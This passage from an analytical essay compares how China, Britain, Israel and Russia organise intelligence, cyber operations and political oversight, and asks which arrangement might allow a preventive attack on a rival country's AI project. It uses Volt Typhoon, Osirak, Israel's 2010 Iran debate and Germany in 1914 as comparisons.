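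All of this depends on why Zhang fell, which outsiders don't know. The official newspaper accused him of political and corruption problems that undermined the party's control of the army. If he was building his own following, a general who merely disagrees with Xi in private may be safer than Christensen fears.

### Chinese hackers in American infrastructure

The best public evidence that China prepares attacks before a crisis comes from intrusions into American infrastructure. In February 2024 the NSA (2024) and its partners announced that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they believed China sponsored, had broken into the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had been inside some of them for years. The agencies concluded that the hackers were preparing for disruptive or destructive attacks in a major crisis, because their targets and behaviour did not fit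 ordinary spying.

The Department of War thinks that in a war China would probably use such access to deter the United States from intervening and to slow its forces down. It believes China could at least cause local disruption lasting days to weeks, for example by shutting down a natural gas pipeline.

None of these reports describes an attempt to sabotage an AI project. American data centres depend on electricity and water, so an intruder in a power company might be able to interrupt a training run without entering the AI company's network. But a two-week power cut would delay a developer by only about two weeks. Delaney's forecast concerns attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and nothing in the public record on Volt Typhoon suggests that China could do that by disrupting utilities. The intrusions are better evidence of China's willingness than of its ability. If the American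 account is right, someone in Beijing accepted years of risk, including the risk that Washington would find out, to keep the option of disrupting utilities open.

Beijing denies responsibility for Volt Typhoon. In October 2024 a Chinese state cybersecurity centre and two partners published a report accusing the United States of hyping Volt Typhoon to cover up its own cyberattacks. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Spokesperson’s Remarks on Report Revealing Truths of US Hyping* (2024) cited two earlier Chinese reports as proof that Volt Typhoon was an international ransomware group. The ministry suggested that American agencies had invented the threat to get more money from Congress. The Record's *Beijing accused of misusing Western research* reports that Trellix, a cybersecurity company, disputed the Chinese centre's use of Western companies' findings to support such claims.

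In April 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had acknowledged at a meeting four months earlier that Beijing was behind the intrusions. According to a summary of the story in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, the officials had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the story "complete disinformation" in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on U.S. Media's Distorted and False Report* (2025). Its spokesman accused the United States of attacking China's critical infrastructure and of authorising the American military to conduct offensive operations against other countries.

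The ransomware explanation is weak, since criminals who want a ransom have little reason to stay hidden in a water company's network for years. But the American agencies have not published most of their evidence, and they have budgets to defend. China's complaint about American operations also has some basis. American law openly authorises the military to make preparations in foreign networks, and a Chinese analyst could read Cyber Command's mission figures much as American analysts read Volt Typhoon.

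### Britain's joint force

Britain created the National Cyber Force in 2020. *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023), published by the force, explains how it works. One commander leads staff from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency; the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), which recruits agents; and the Ministry of Defence and its science laboratory. Once the force reaches its planned size, about half its people will come from defence and half from the intelligence agencies.

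This seems a closer merger of spying and attack than the American one, but responsibility above the commander is divided. The foreign and defence secretaries are jointly accountable for the force, ministers must approve its operations, and the National Security Council sets its priorities. The minister in charge of diplomacy therefore has a formal part in the decision, whereas in 1912 the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, learned of a war council some days after it had met.

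A separate body, the Joint Intelligence Committee in the Cabinet Office, prepares assessments for ministers from the reporting of all the agencies. The heads of GCHQ and MI6 sit on it, but neither controls it. Britain also has an AI Security Institute, a civilian government body that tests advanced models and could tell ministers whether a claim about a foreign model made technical sense.

A separate committee can still get things wrong. In 2002 the government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons that drew on the committee's work. Two years later, an official review led by Lord Butler found that the dossier's judgments had gone to the outer limits of the available intelligence. The analysts were separate from the military but not from the prime minister, who had wanted a strong case. British ministers would also rely heavily on American intelligence about China, so London might repeat the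 mistake if the NSA misread an intercepted message.

The National Cyber Force says it generally builds "blocks of capability" that it can adapt to different tasks, and avoids spending heavily on specialised ones unless they are critical. It also finds that interfering with an adversary's systems over time, so that people stop trusting their data, often works better than shutting the systems down. Both approaches suit operations against terrorists and propagandists. Attacking a well-defended laboratory would probably require the specialised preparation that the force tries to avoid, so Britain is less likely to have such an attack ready.

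The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge outside the chain of command, reviews how the force uses its legal powers. The foreign secretary can authorise many operations abroad under the Intelligence Services Act without a judge's prior approval, so the commissioner mostly reviews them afterwards. A tribunal hears complaints from people who think the agencies have acted unlawfully against them, but engineers at a Chinese laboratory are unlikely to file one.

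Parliament's role is the most disputed. The force says that the Intelligence and Security Committee, which has nine members from both houses, provides parliamentary oversight. But the 2013 law that governs the committee names only GCHQ, MI6 and the domestic agency MI5. A memorandum between the committee and the prime minister determines what else it can oversee, including intelligence work in the Ministry of Defence. In the early 2020s the committee complained repeatedly that ministers refused to update the memorandum even though intelligence work had spread to other departments. The Defence Committee can question the ministry about its half of the force, but has no regular access to secret material.

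The law also bars the Intelligence and Security Committee from examining ongoing operations unless the prime minister asks for its view or the government volunteers the information. That rule makes sense for a raid that lasts a night, but access to a foreign laboratory might last for years, and ministers could treat it as a continuing operation throughout. The committee could then examine the preparation only after the government had used or lost the access.

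Parliament has no right to be told before an open strike. Since the Iraq war, governments have often asked the House of Commons to vote before military action, but Theresa May's government joined the bombing of Syrian chemical weapons sites in 2018 without a vote. A prime minister who wanted to attack would mainly have to persuade the cabinet.

### Israel's intelligence monopoly and its cabinet

Israel has attacked other countries' nuclear programmes several times, and people who took part have described the arguments that preceded the attacks. Those arguments are the closest thing on the public record to a debate about a preventive attack on a rival AI project, though none of the targets belonged to a country with nuclear weapons.

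Israel's Unit 8200, which intercepts communications and carries out cyber operations, belongs to the Military Intelligence Directorate. The directorate's research division also writes the main national intelligence estimate. One general is therefore responsible for much of Israel's access to adversaries' communications and networks, and for its most influential assessment of the threat. He reports to the chief of the General Staff, whose officers plan the country's wars. On paper, these powers are more concentrated than in the United States.

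Egypt attacked Israel in 1973 when Israeli military intelligence was convinced that it would not. The Agranat Commission, which investigated the failure, blamed an estimate that nobody else was equipped to challenge. Mossad and the foreign ministry then strengthened their own research, and military intelligence set up a small office to argue against its own conclusions. These reforms did not prevent Hamas's surprise attack on 7 October 2023. The New York Times reported that an analyst in Unit 8200 had warned three months earlier that Hamas was rehearsing a plan the army already had. A colonel dismissed her warning as imaginary. The ministers who could have acted on it do not seem to have heard it.

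Mossad, which runs spies and secret operations abroad, answers directly to the prime minister. No statute sets out its powers. Its chief can object to a military plan without going through the generals, and some have. In 1981 the heads of both Mossad and military intelligence opposed bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor. Menachem Begin's cabinet approved the raid anyway, after a long debate and with several ministers voting against it. Shimon Peres, the opposition leader, found out and wrote to Begin urging him to call it off.

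In 2010 the objections had more effect. Israeli television reported two years later that Benjamin Netanyahu and his defence minister, Ehud Barak, had told the security chiefs to prepare the forces for a possible strike on Iran. Meir Dagan, the head of Mossad, replied that only the cabinet could make a decision that might lead to war. The chief of staff, Gabi Ashkenazi, also objected. According to Barak, Ashkenazi said the army did not yet have the capability. People close to Ashkenazi said he had prepared the option but advised against using it.

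Barak could not easily find out which was true, and neither can anyone else. Moltke's refusal to turn the army east in 1914 was just as hard to check, but Ashkenazi's claim may have prevented an attack. Barak later said that the army was ready in 2011, and that two ministers in the inner circle then withdrew their support. He was defending his own record in both accounts, but they agree with Dagan's that the prime minister needed the support of other politicians.

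Israel's Basic Law now requires the government or a committee of ministers to approve a war, or a major military action that is almost certain to lead to one. The government must then inform the Knesset's Foreign Affairs and Defense Committee as soon as possible. A subcommittee oversees the secret services behind closed doors, but the governing coalition normally has the majority. Secret sabotage that seemed unlikely to start a war might not need the full procedure, which leaves Israel with the same weakness as the United States.

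### Russia's rival services

Russia has three main intelligence services, and all of them hack. The Federal Security Service (FSB) works mostly at home and in former Soviet countries, and the Foreign Intelligence Service (SVR) spies abroad. The military service, still known as the GRU, is part of the General Staff. The United States has charged GRU officers with attacks that cut off electricity in Ukraine. The heads of the FSB and the SVR answer to the president, who also commands the armed forces.

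Russia's intelligence services compete and do not always know what the others are doing. In 2016 the company CrowdStrike found two Russian groups inside the Democratic National Committee's network. The groups had stolen some of the same passwords and showed no sign of working together. Western governments have since linked one group to the SVR and the other to the GRU. In an AI crisis, one service might be quietly reading an American laboratory's messages when another damaged the laboratory's computers.

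What is known about the invasion of Ukraine suggests that competition of this kind does not give Vladimir Putin several independent estimates, although in principle it could. According to Western and Ukrainian officials, the FSB led the Kremlin to expect that Ukraine's government would quickly collapse. Three days before the invasion, Putin questioned his Security Council on television and corrected the head of the SVR, who had stumbled over what he was supposed to recommend. The upper house of parliament then unanimously approved the use of troops abroad.

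This evidence is thin. The officials who described the FSB's advice were Russia's enemies, and the televised meeting was staged. There is also little public sign that Russia has a plan to disrupt foreign AI, or is close enough to the frontier to think it could win the race by doing so.

### Which arrangement most resembles Germany in 1914

The table gives the likely division of work in a decision about a rival AI project. For China and Russia it is largely inference.

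| | Who estimates | Who holds access | Who plans | Who outside could object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Ministry of State Security, military intelligence | Cyberspace Force, Ministry of State Security | Joint Staff Department, Cyberspace Force | Nobody known |
| Britain | Joint Intelligence Committee | GCHQ, MI6, National Cyber Force | National Cyber Force, Ministry of Defence | A parliamentary committee and a judge, mostly afterwards |
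| Israel | Military intelligence, Mossad | Unit 8200, Mossad | General Staff, or Mossad for secret operations | A Knesset subcommittee |
| Russia | FSB, SVR and GRU separately | The same three | General Staff and the services themselves | Nobody effective |

China's arrangement is the closest to the German one. The planners answer to Xi Jinping, who alone has authority over both military plans and foreign policy. No foreign minister sits on the Central Military Commission, and Xi does not need a cabinet's consent. If the Cyberspace Force told him that it would lose its access to an American laboratory within a month, no independent body is known to be able to check the claim.

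Xi has much more power over his staff than Wilhelm II had over his, though. Wilhelm depended on generals with enormous prestige, and Moltke could tell him to his face that an order was impossible. Xi has removed most of his top commanders and controls foreign policy far more firmly than Wilhelm did. Chinese officers are unlikely to push an unwilling Xi into an attack, and more likely to let him order one they privately expect to fail.

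Russia also has a single ruler, but no single staff with one plan. Unlike the Kaiser with his generals, Putin can play his services off against each other, but this helps him only if they are willing to tell him different things.

Of the four countries, Britain most fully separates assessing a threat from acting on it. The people who would disrupt a laboratory do not write the assessment of how dangerous it is, and two ministers with different responsibilities answer for what they do. Israel separates the two much less, since military intelligence does both. Yet Israel has the best-documented case of insiders stopping a preventive attack. In 2010 the prime minister's security chiefs told him that he lacked the authority or the means to launch one, and he also needed the agreement of colleagues he could not order to give it.
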